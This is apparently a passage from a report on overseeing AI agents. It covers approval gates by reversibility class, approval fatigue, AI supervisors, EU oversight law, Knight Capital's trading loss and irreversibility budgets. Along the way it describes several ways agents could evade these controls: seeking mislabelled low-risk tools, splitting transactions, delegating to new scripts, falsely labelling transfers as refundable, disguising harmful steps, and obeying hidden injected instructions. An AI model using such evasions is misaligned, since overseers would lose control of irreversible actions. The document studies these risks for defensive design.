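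Training an agent to be careful with its tools may not teach it to ask questions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained models learned to ask which person the user meant when a contact's name was ambiguous.

### Could a brain-like AGI have such a penalty?

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write the penalty into its reward function without being able to read its learned world model. Relative reachability looks hopeless for this. Krakovna and colleagues calculated it from the routes between all pairs of states, and a world with only a million states has a trillion pairs. The states that matter, such as "the lease is still in force", would also exist only as learned concepts that the Steering Subsystem can't access.

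AUP requires less of programmers. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal was a number computed from pictures, and they didn't need to know what it meant. Programmers could compute similar numbers from a brain-like AGI's camera and microphone input, and train a separate network to estimate how well the AGI could control each one. The reward function could then penalize actions that changed these estimates.

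It would detect disasters such as a felled pear tree, which changes the view from the window, but miss others such as a cancelled lease, which changes hardly anything a camera can record. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary abilities. A capable AI would also predict the consequences of its actions better than the separate network could, and wherever their predictions differed, the AI might find a nearest unblocked strategy. AUP also penalises gains in ability, so it could discourage the AI from reading a manual that would make it more capable.

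A brain-like AGI also keeps learning after deployment, so it might learn about a penalty by doing something irreversible to a real customer. Grinsztajn and colleagues' method could help because its network needs no labels and can learn from recordings before the agent takes its first action. For example, it could learn from videos that breaking a glass is irreversible, since they show glasses breaking but not mending themselves.

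But to block an action in advance, the network has to evaluate it from what the AI perceives and what the AI is about to do. This works when the action is pushing a box against a wall. But at a computer, pressing Enter is the same movement whether it saves a file or deletes a database, and the only difference may be what the AI knows about the command it just typed.

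## Reversibility classes: approval before actions that cannot be undone

Many AI agents act through named tools, such as one that sends a message or deletes a file. These actions are easier to tell apart than presses of Enter, which look the same whatever they do. Software between the agent and its tools can read each request and hold risky ones until the supervisor approves them, which is called pre-approval. Like the waiting period for mergers, it puts the review before the action, when refusing is still easy. It works whatever the agent's motives are, because even an agent that would rather act first has to wait.

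No supervisor has time to approve every request, so someone has to decide which ones to hold for approval. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting requests by how far the supervisor or the agent could undo the result.

### Five classes

The proposal has five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
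| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

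Reading a database is R0, for example, and creating a new table is R2. Closing a browser tab is R3, because the tab may contain unsaved work. An agent may still take an R4 action if the supervisor explicitly authorises it.

The earlier state can be restored exactly, as R1 requires, only if someone has recorded it in full, the agent can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A detailed log can meet only the first of these conditions.

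The classes sort actions by how reversible they are, not by how much harm they could do. A restorable change to a hospital's medication list could hurt someone before anybody restored the list, so Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to supplement limits based on severity.

### A public message that people have already read

Suppose an agent posts on a company's public forum that a popular product will be discontinued. The claim is false, and ten minutes later the supervisor tells the agent to delete the post. The agent does so at once, and the forum looks as it did before.

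The first two requirements are met, since the forum's earlier contents are on record and the agent had the right to delete its own posts. The third isn't, because deleting the post doesn't change the fact that forty customers have read it and one of them has already ordered from a competitor.

Publishing a correction wouldn't move the post into R2 either. Compensation has to reach a result the company accepts as equivalent, at a cost it can know in advance. The company doesn't know who copied the post or where they sent it, so it can't tell what a sufficient correction would cost.

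The gate has to classify the post before anyone has read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored copy. The sender might delete the post quickly enough that nobody reads it, but the classification can't depend on that. A company that adapts the classes to its own systems may not move these deliveries to a lower class.

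Side effects are harder to classify. If an agent changes a shared calendar and the software notifies the guests, the current rule classifies the action only by whether the agent can restore the calendar. A stricter reader would count the notification as a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

### How the gate decides

When the agent calls a tool, the gate looks up the tool in a registry, which gives each tool a class based on its broadest effect. More specific rules can lower the class for a request, but only if it matches a narrow description of something safe. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it may contain a function that changes something, so beginning with SELECT isn't enough to lower its class. The gate treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

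By default, the gate requires human approval for any action classed R2 or higher. The agent's existing permissions govern R0 and R1 actions. These settings would have held the deletion of PocketOS's database for approval if the agent's request had gone through the gate.

A company can move some actions down to R1 by saving the earlier state first. For instance, before the agent overwrites a private file, the system makes a copy and confirms that it exists. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class and the gate requires approval. The gate checks only for this confirmation. It doesn't make the copy or verify that the copy is complete.

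Steps that are harmless individually can also disclose data when combined. An agent might read a confidential document and then open a web page whose address contains a sentence from it. The gate therefore has a session guard, which records whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has done so, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

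This safeguard depends heavily on labeling tools correctly, because an agent that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to look for a tool whose reversibility class was too low. That would be another case of the nearest unblocked strategy.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers, programs that offer tools to AI agents through a common standard. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between. At the default setting, the gate would require approval for about a third of the tools (172), before applying the rules for specific requests. The labels, which AI helped to draft, are judgements about what the tools can do and don't measure how often their use causes irreversible harm.

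Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. This comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi was one of the paper's two authors and saw the AI's suggestions first. But the 51% match rate suggests that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation.

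The disagreement was worst in R1, the only class in which the gate lets an agent change something without approval. The review covered all 31 tools with this label and moved 30 of them into higher classes, which require approval, partly because it made stricter assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. If those assumptions are right, the registry would let an agent use almost every "restorable" tool without the necessary approval.

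Tool developers can also attach their own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the classes differed from the registry's. In 20 cases, the agent could have proceeded under the hints but would have had to ask under the registry. In 41 cases, it would have had to ask under the hints but could have proceeded under the registry. The hints also can't mark an action as compensable.

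### How often the gate asks

To estimate the burden on the supervisor, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often the gate would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. In the 1,209 runs where nobody was attacking the agent, the gate would have stopped it 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule requiring approval for every action except reading would have stopped it 1,895 times.

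So the five classes didn't reduce the number of prompts to the supervisor. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a prompt, compared with 118 under the simple rule. A rule that held only high-severity actions for approval would have produced 1,087 prompts.

The gate did better in the remaining runs, where attackers had hidden instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions, the simple rule before 18, and the high-severity rule before 9. The gate caught 11 more than the simple rule only because it treated web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

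These counts come from a replay, so nobody answered the approval prompts. A refusal early in a run might have changed the rest of the run, and a tired person might have approved all 29 attacks.

### Restoring the old state can erase new work

The case for letting an agent take R1 actions without asking is that someone can reverse them later. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small artificial files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring an earlier snapshot. In all four versions of the test, this restored the snapshot perfectly but erased the colleague's work.

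Two other, more careful methods kept the colleague's work. One did not restore any file that had changed since the agent's edit and left the decision to a person. The other compared the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's changes. If the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

A database test had a more misleading result. The agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the researchers deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the beginning and the end would have shown complete success, even though the new row was lost.

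Recovery can also depend on details you can't learn from a tool's name. After someone closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich text editor, the kind with bold and italics.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so we can't tell from them how often recovery fails in practice. But a change can become harder to reverse as other people build on it, so "act, then notify" is safe only if somebody reads the notification soon.

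### Whether the person asked really decides

A gate protects against a harmful action only if the person it asks refuses. Suppose the gate holds a share g of all harmful actions, and the supervisor wrongly approves a share m of those. The share prevented is:

g(1 − m)

In an invented example, a broad gate holds 95% of harmful actions (g = 0.95), but it sends the supervisor so many prompts that she approves 60% of the harmful actions it holds (m = 0.6). It therefore prevents 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of all harmful actions. A narrower gate holds only 70%, but she reads its prompts properly and approves 20% of the harmful ones, so it prevents 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Asking less often can therefore prevent more harm. The replay by Waghmare and Sufi gives some idea of g but none of m.

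People who see too many approval prompts stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is part of a larger problem, in which overseeing AI weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. The person approving an agent's actions is usually also doing her own work, and she has to follow the agent's plan, tools and long written reasoning, which arrive faster than she can read. Research on automation has found that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own view, as they nearly always do when answering an approval prompt.

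Expertise is a limited safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also expect expertise to fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and are less prepared when they have to step in. Someone who hasn't set up a database herself for two years may not notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong one.

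This position paper draws on other people's research, some of it on quite different activities such as writing essays with a chatbot. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions people approve. But AI companies report the same problem. According to the Singapore Consensus, an international report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue is a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this weakness by wearing the reviewer out or showing her a harmless-looking summary.

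Anthropic has also studied how people use its agents. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupt it more often. The agents check in more often as tasks become more complex. Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise, by watching the agent's overall direction and stepping in when it looks wrong. That works for a long programming task, but not for a deletion that takes a single step.

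Most proposals therefore keep the prompts but use them for fewer actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require fresh approval from the owner for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments, and let agents read low-risk material freely. It says that how many prompts to use is an unsolved problem, since too many lead to mechanical approval, and with too few, a prompt may come only after the irreversible step. It also criticises prompts like "Allow this action?" because they don't show the person what power she is giving the agent. Including a reversibility class could improve such a prompt, since "Delete this disk, which holds the live database and its backups, with no way to restore them" is much harder to approve by reflex.

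Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and give them enough ordinary work to keep their skills. They also want developers to add deliberate friction at the moments that matter most. All of these measures take time, while companies mostly buy agents to save time.

### An AI supervisor that may intervene once

Another option is to have a second AI review the requests, since it can read the hundredth as carefully as the first. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well this works when the agent makes honest mistakes.

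The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A supervising model watched a recording of each run. Before every irreversible step (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or the declaration that the job was finished), it saw the pending action and could allow it or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and was not told whether the run would fail.

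To score an intervention, the researchers restored the simulated shop to the moment before the step, substituted the supervisor's action and let the original agent continue five times. They also let the agent continue five times from its own action, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

One failed run shows how much the exact step matters. Its acceptance check recorded an email to a customer about her compensation as missing or incomplete, which suggests that the agent had sent a faulty one. In a separate test, where models saw the whole run and knew it had failed, several rewrote that email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with its own email, a score of +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, compared with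 three successes in five continuations from that point without the change, a score of −60.

The live test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score covers all 87 runs and deducts 5 points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Improvement in failing runs | False alarms in good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
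| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the good ones alone. But even the best raised the success rate in failing runs by less than half. They were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at choosing the one action that would fix it.

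GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest gap between explaining failures and preventing them. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole of a failed run, among the best results, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or order. The agent could then repeat its mistake after the supervisor had used its only intervention. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference between the two tests, so this weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

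A real supervising AI could hold the pending action and call a person instead of repairing the run by itself. The person would then see a few suspicious requests rather than all of them. The runs had 17 irreversible steps on average, far more than most people would want to check. Canale and Soulis didn't test this arrangement, and their agents weren't trying to deceive the supervisor. A dishonest agent would have a reason to make a harmful step look routine.

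### Learning when to ask

An agent could also learn from the supervisor's answers and ask less often over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, 2025) studies when this is safe. In its model, an agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances.

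Small risks compound quickly over repeated actions. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each action has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 actions (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The agent also can't learn by trying everything once, as many learning algorithms do, because one of the things it tries may be catastrophic.

The first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor in a fixed share of situations forever or face near-certain catastrophe. If new situations have nothing in common with old ones, the mentor's earlier answers don't help, and every action the agent takes alone is a guess.

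The outlook improves under two assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second is that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting where mistakes don't matter. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that, under these assumptions, does almost as well as the mentor in the long run and asks for help in a share of situations that falls towards zero. The total number of questions can still grow. As a hypothetical example, if it rose with the square root of the number of actions, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 actions and 1,000 times in its first million.

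Both assumptions could fail for a real agent. The command to delete a test database may be almost identical to the command to delete a live one, so an agent with a poor sense of similarity would apply the mentor's answer for one to the other. The guarantee also compares the agent with its mentor, however good or bad she is. If approval fatigue has led her to allow everything, the agent will learn to do the same and stop asking.

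### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires designers to make sure people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

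Article 14 explicitly requires approval before action in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. This includes Article 14,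 which is in the second section.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards won't satisfy EU law for some irreversible actions, including emails to outsiders, payments, changes to live databases and the release of new code. They argue that the system must let someone intervene in real time, for example through a prompt before each high-impact action, if the provider's own risk assessment finds that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law doesn't require approval in advance if the remaining risk is acceptable.

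Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant and fills the post the same afternoon. A reviewer who finds the mistake a week later can't give the applicant the job, because somebody else now has it. This is a plausible case for approval in advance, because the harm affects the applicant's rights and a later review can't repair it. An ordinary coding agent that deletes a company's bookings may do equally permanent damage, but it will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

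Nannini and colleagues also suggest that when the system holds an action for approval, it should suspend only the steps that depend on the result. An agent arranging an office move could collect quotes from removal firms while it waited for permission to give up the lease. Waiting would then delay less of the work, which weakens one of the agent's reasons to act without asking.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 suits agents at all. Article 14 depends on people being able to follow what the system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse it. An agent may work too fast for people to follow, and after an irreversible action there may be no safe earlier state to restore.

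One reading of the law would partly close this gap. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't effective enough by itself, providers would have to design for oversight that anticipates it. A gate that holds irreversible actions would be an obvious way to do this.

But companies that use an agent have much lighter duties than the company that builds it. They must assign oversight to competent people and follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't clearly oblige them to set up complex oversight measures, even those the provider has specified. If a provider's instructions say to hold every action from R2 upwards for approval, it is unclear whether a customer that never set up the gate would be breaking the law.

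## Knight Capital: limits on how much can happen before someone looks

An agent that takes thousands of small actions an hour can't wait for a person to approve each one. Its supervisor can set a rate limit, which caps how much the agent may do, or how much irreversible effect it may cause, before it must stop for review. Stock markets have used similar caps for years, because trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had no working cap on one of its programs, and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading.

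### The missed server

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into a series of smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

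In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. On August 1 the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the exchanges and traded 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

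Knight could have caught the error before trading began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But that limit wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began running Power Peg too.

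This was a software fault, and no agent was trying to finish before anyone could object. Knight's staff were also watching for much of the 45 minutes and could see that something was wrong, but they didn't know what it was or how to stop it.

### What each minute cost

Knight's $460 million loss works out to about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of $148 million a minute. Knight eventually lost about 7% of their value.

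The table uses these averages to estimate the loss if Knight had stopped sooner, or if an automatic cap had blocked new orders.

| What stops the orders | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, after 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Staff, after 10 minutes | $1.48 billion | $102 million |
| Staff, after 1 minute | $148 million | $10.2 million |
| Cap of $100 million | $100 million | $6.9 million |
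| Cap of $2 million | $2 million | $140,000 |

At the average pace, the router would have reached the $2 million cap in less than a second. The real pace probably varied, especially after the failed repair. This variation affects the rows that depend on staff much more than the caps, which limit the size of the position however fast it grows. Smaller positions would have moved prices less, so the true losses in the lower rows might have been even smaller.

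A cap has to count outstanding orders as well as completed trades, or those orders can push the position over the limit after the router stops. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but the limits didn't count outstanding orders. A $2 million trigger might have been too low for a broker that handled about a tenth of American trading in listed shares. But even the $100 million cap would have prevented more than 98% of the loss.

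A cap on exposure also works even if no one predicted the cause of the error. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Caps, price bands and trading halts

American brokers were already supposed to have such caps. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates, or that exceed price or size limits individually or "over a short period of time". The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks.

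The rule lets the broker set the cap. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, SEC staff explained in 2014 that setting it requires "reasonable business judgment". Knight's compliance department had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

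Exchanges have limits of their own. A price band prevents a stock from trading outside a range around its recent price, and trading in that stock pauses if the price stays at the edge of the range. These pauses can become very common in a crisis. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28% of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had at least one pause in March 2020, compared with 1.4% that January.

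A market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading in all shares. Current American rules stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A market-wide halt is a poor defence against an error like Knight's, because a broker can buy some stocks and sell others on a huge scale without making the index fall 7%.

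### Whether halts work

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. They used them on only one day before 2020, then four times in ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA and six financial firms reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became steadier once trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

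This is limited evidence, since nobody knows how those four days would have gone without a halt. On all four days, the index also fell further after trading resumed. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, sees no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen suggests that the market would probably have been fine without them.

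Halts may also encourage the behavior they are supposed to prevent. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors who expect a halt know they won't be able to sell while news keeps arriving, so some sell early. The price has to drop to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and makes others sell too. Economists call this the "magnet effect". As the model predicted, S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 became more volatile and traded more heavily as the market approached a threshold for a halt.

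China's experience seems to fit the magnet effect. It introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016 and quickly abolished it after the breaker tripped on two of the first four days. Another study, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found the effect in index and individual stock prices, though part of its evidence comes from a small group of stocks.

Other researchers have looked for a magnet effect and not found one. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as an interruption approached. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body with an interest in defending halts, reports that traders also held back before the American halts in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, but had no data on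 the 20% threshold, which ends trading for the day.

The disagreement may be partly about how long traders expect to be unable to trade. In Chen's model, traders sell because they fear being stuck, and they have less to fear from a short interruption. A magnet effect is also hard to separate from the ordinary turbulence of a market that has just fallen 6%.

An AI agent close to its own limit could have a similar reason to hurry. If it expects the coming review to end its project, it may use the rest of its allowance on the step it most wants to complete. The cap still limits the total damage, whereas a trading halt doesn't limit how much traders can sell before it begins.

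### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposed a cap of this kind in March 2026 for military AI agents. Each action has a score, ι, from 0 for something fully reversible, such as reading a database, to 1 for something that nobody can undo, such as transmitting an authorisation to fire a weapon. The score depends on whether people can reverse the change, how much it affects and how urgently they would have to reverse it. The agent keeps a running total:

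I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and aₜ its latest. When the total reaches B, the budget the commander sets for each mission, the agent must pause and ask a person to authorise it again. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can object in advance.

Suppose the agent arranging the office move has a budget of 2.0. The scores are invented.

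| Action | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the old lease | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Ask removal firms for quotes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3. Draft a floor plan | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4. Reserve a moving date | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5. Order packing crates | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6. Email the date to all staff | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7. Pay the removal firm's deposit | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 8. Cancel the old internet contract | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 9. Give the old furniture away | 0.8 | 2.8 |
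| 10. Give up the old lease | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The agent pauses after the eighth action, so its supervisor can still save the furniture and the lease. If the budget were 2.1, the agent would have 0.1 left after that action. Sahoo's rule checks the total after each action, so the agent would give the furniture away and reach 2.8 before pausing. The overshoot is always less than 1, but a single action that scores 1 can be a disaster. Checking the projected total before each action would prevent the overshoot.

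Sahoo hasn't tested the budget, only worked through an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing, each with a budget of 5.0. The lowest remaining budget reported is 71%, so no drone runs out. Sahoo acknowledges that the scores need calibrating against evidence. This could be difficult, since Waghmare and Sufi had trouble sorting actions consistently into just five classes.

### A simulated test

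*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) tested a related design in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents worked for one company, which could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order and had its own rate limit. A sudden rise in suppliers' prices then gave them all a reason to buy at once.

Their version measures irreversibility in money. The company loses 25% of the value of an average purchase, but the system assumes a loss of 52%, which only one purchase in 20 would exceed. It deducts this assumed loss from a budget shared by all the agents, and blocks any purchase that would exceed what remains.

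With only the individual limits, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, although no agent broke a rule. Losses grew with the number of agents, from within the tolerance with ten agents to 48 times the tolerance with a thousand. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about half of it.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once losses reached the tolerance. It worked almost perfectly when it detected losses instantly, but losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance when the detection delay was as long as the buying rush.

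The budget works only if the prices are correct. When the system charged half the proper amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When it charged four times too much, the agents could complete only 5% of their proposed purchases, by value. Overcharging is the safer mistake, because a supervisor soon notices that little is getting done. The researchers built the correct prices into the simulation, but a real company would have to estimate them.

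### Large actions, small actions and several agents

A limit on the number of actions does little to stop a single action with a large effect, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Scoring actions by their effect helps, but the agent with the office lease could still give up the lease as its first action, which would use 1.0 of its 2.0 budget and trigger no pause. One fix is to combine the budget with advance approval for any action above a certain score. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a similar pair of limits for agents that deal with a bank's customers. A human decides on any action above a ceiling, and a second ceiling applies to the total over a set period.

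Small actions can also add up to something irreversible. Suppose a company has ten copies of an archive, and an agent may delete two files a day. The first nine deletions lose no data, because another copy remains. On the fifth day the agent deletes the last copy without breaking the daily limit. A running total across days might catch this, but if every deletion scores 0.1, all ten add up to only 1.0. The system would have to rescore the remaining copies after each deletion, so that deleting the last copy scores 1.

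Budgets that reset are vulnerable to the same problem. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, 72% of the actions in a campaign spread over three budget periods got through. A single budget for all three periods either blocked too much or made no difference.

When work is divided among several agents, each with its own limit, Sahoo adds a collective budget. The eight drones' individual limits add up to 40 points, but together they can use only 25. Any new agent or script that an agent starts would have to draw on the same budget, because otherwise the agent could get around the limit by delegating.

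A shared budget also stops someone from avoiding the limit by splitting up a transaction. In the simulation, colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the individual checks, and all of it went through. With the shared budget, $459,000 went through however finely they divided it, and a further limit on each agent's share reduced this to $200,000. But when the agents falsely labelled the transfers as refundable, $1 million went through, so the system has to assign the labels itself.

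Adding up the agents' scores can still underestimate the danger, because agents often make the same mistake at the same time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded tests in which researchers hid a malicious instruction in material that many agents read. On average, a single instruction led 84% of them to take the same outside action. A shared cause can also make losses harder to recover. When the simulated price rise cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs even with the shared budget. Raising the charges fixed this only if the system detected the change almost immediately.

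### Emergencies

A pause can also do harm. Suppose an agent that manages a building has used up its budget when a pipe bursts at 3 a.m. If it has to wait until someone wakes up, the water will ruin the floor below.

In this case the agent shouldn't need any budget, because closing the main valve is easy to reverse and scores close to 0. Sahoo's design includes a restricted mode in which an agent may take only reversible actions, and it could still close the valve in that mode. A fire is a harder case, because turning on the sprinklers could destroy a library's books too.

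The supervisor could approve a separate emergency allowance in advance. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, lets an owner set an emergency policy alongside the ordinary daily, weekly and monthly budgets. An action goes ahead if any one policy permits it, so using a generous emergency policy can become the nearest unblocked strategy for an agent that has reached its ordinary limits. The owner has to approve any change that widens an agent's powers, but that doesn't help if the original policy was too broad. It would be safer to release the emergency allowance only when something outside the agent's control, such as a smoke detector, confirms the emergency.

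Another option is to keep someone on call who can approve actions beyond the limit. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a spent budget blocked most purchases after the rush, including routine ones. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra purchases per period brought the completion rate after the rush back to 93% and added $75,000 in exposure. But people on call need time to think. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing agents down or pausing the less important ones when the queue exceeds it. That would keep urgent requests, like the one about the burst pipe, from waiting behind dozens of routine ones.

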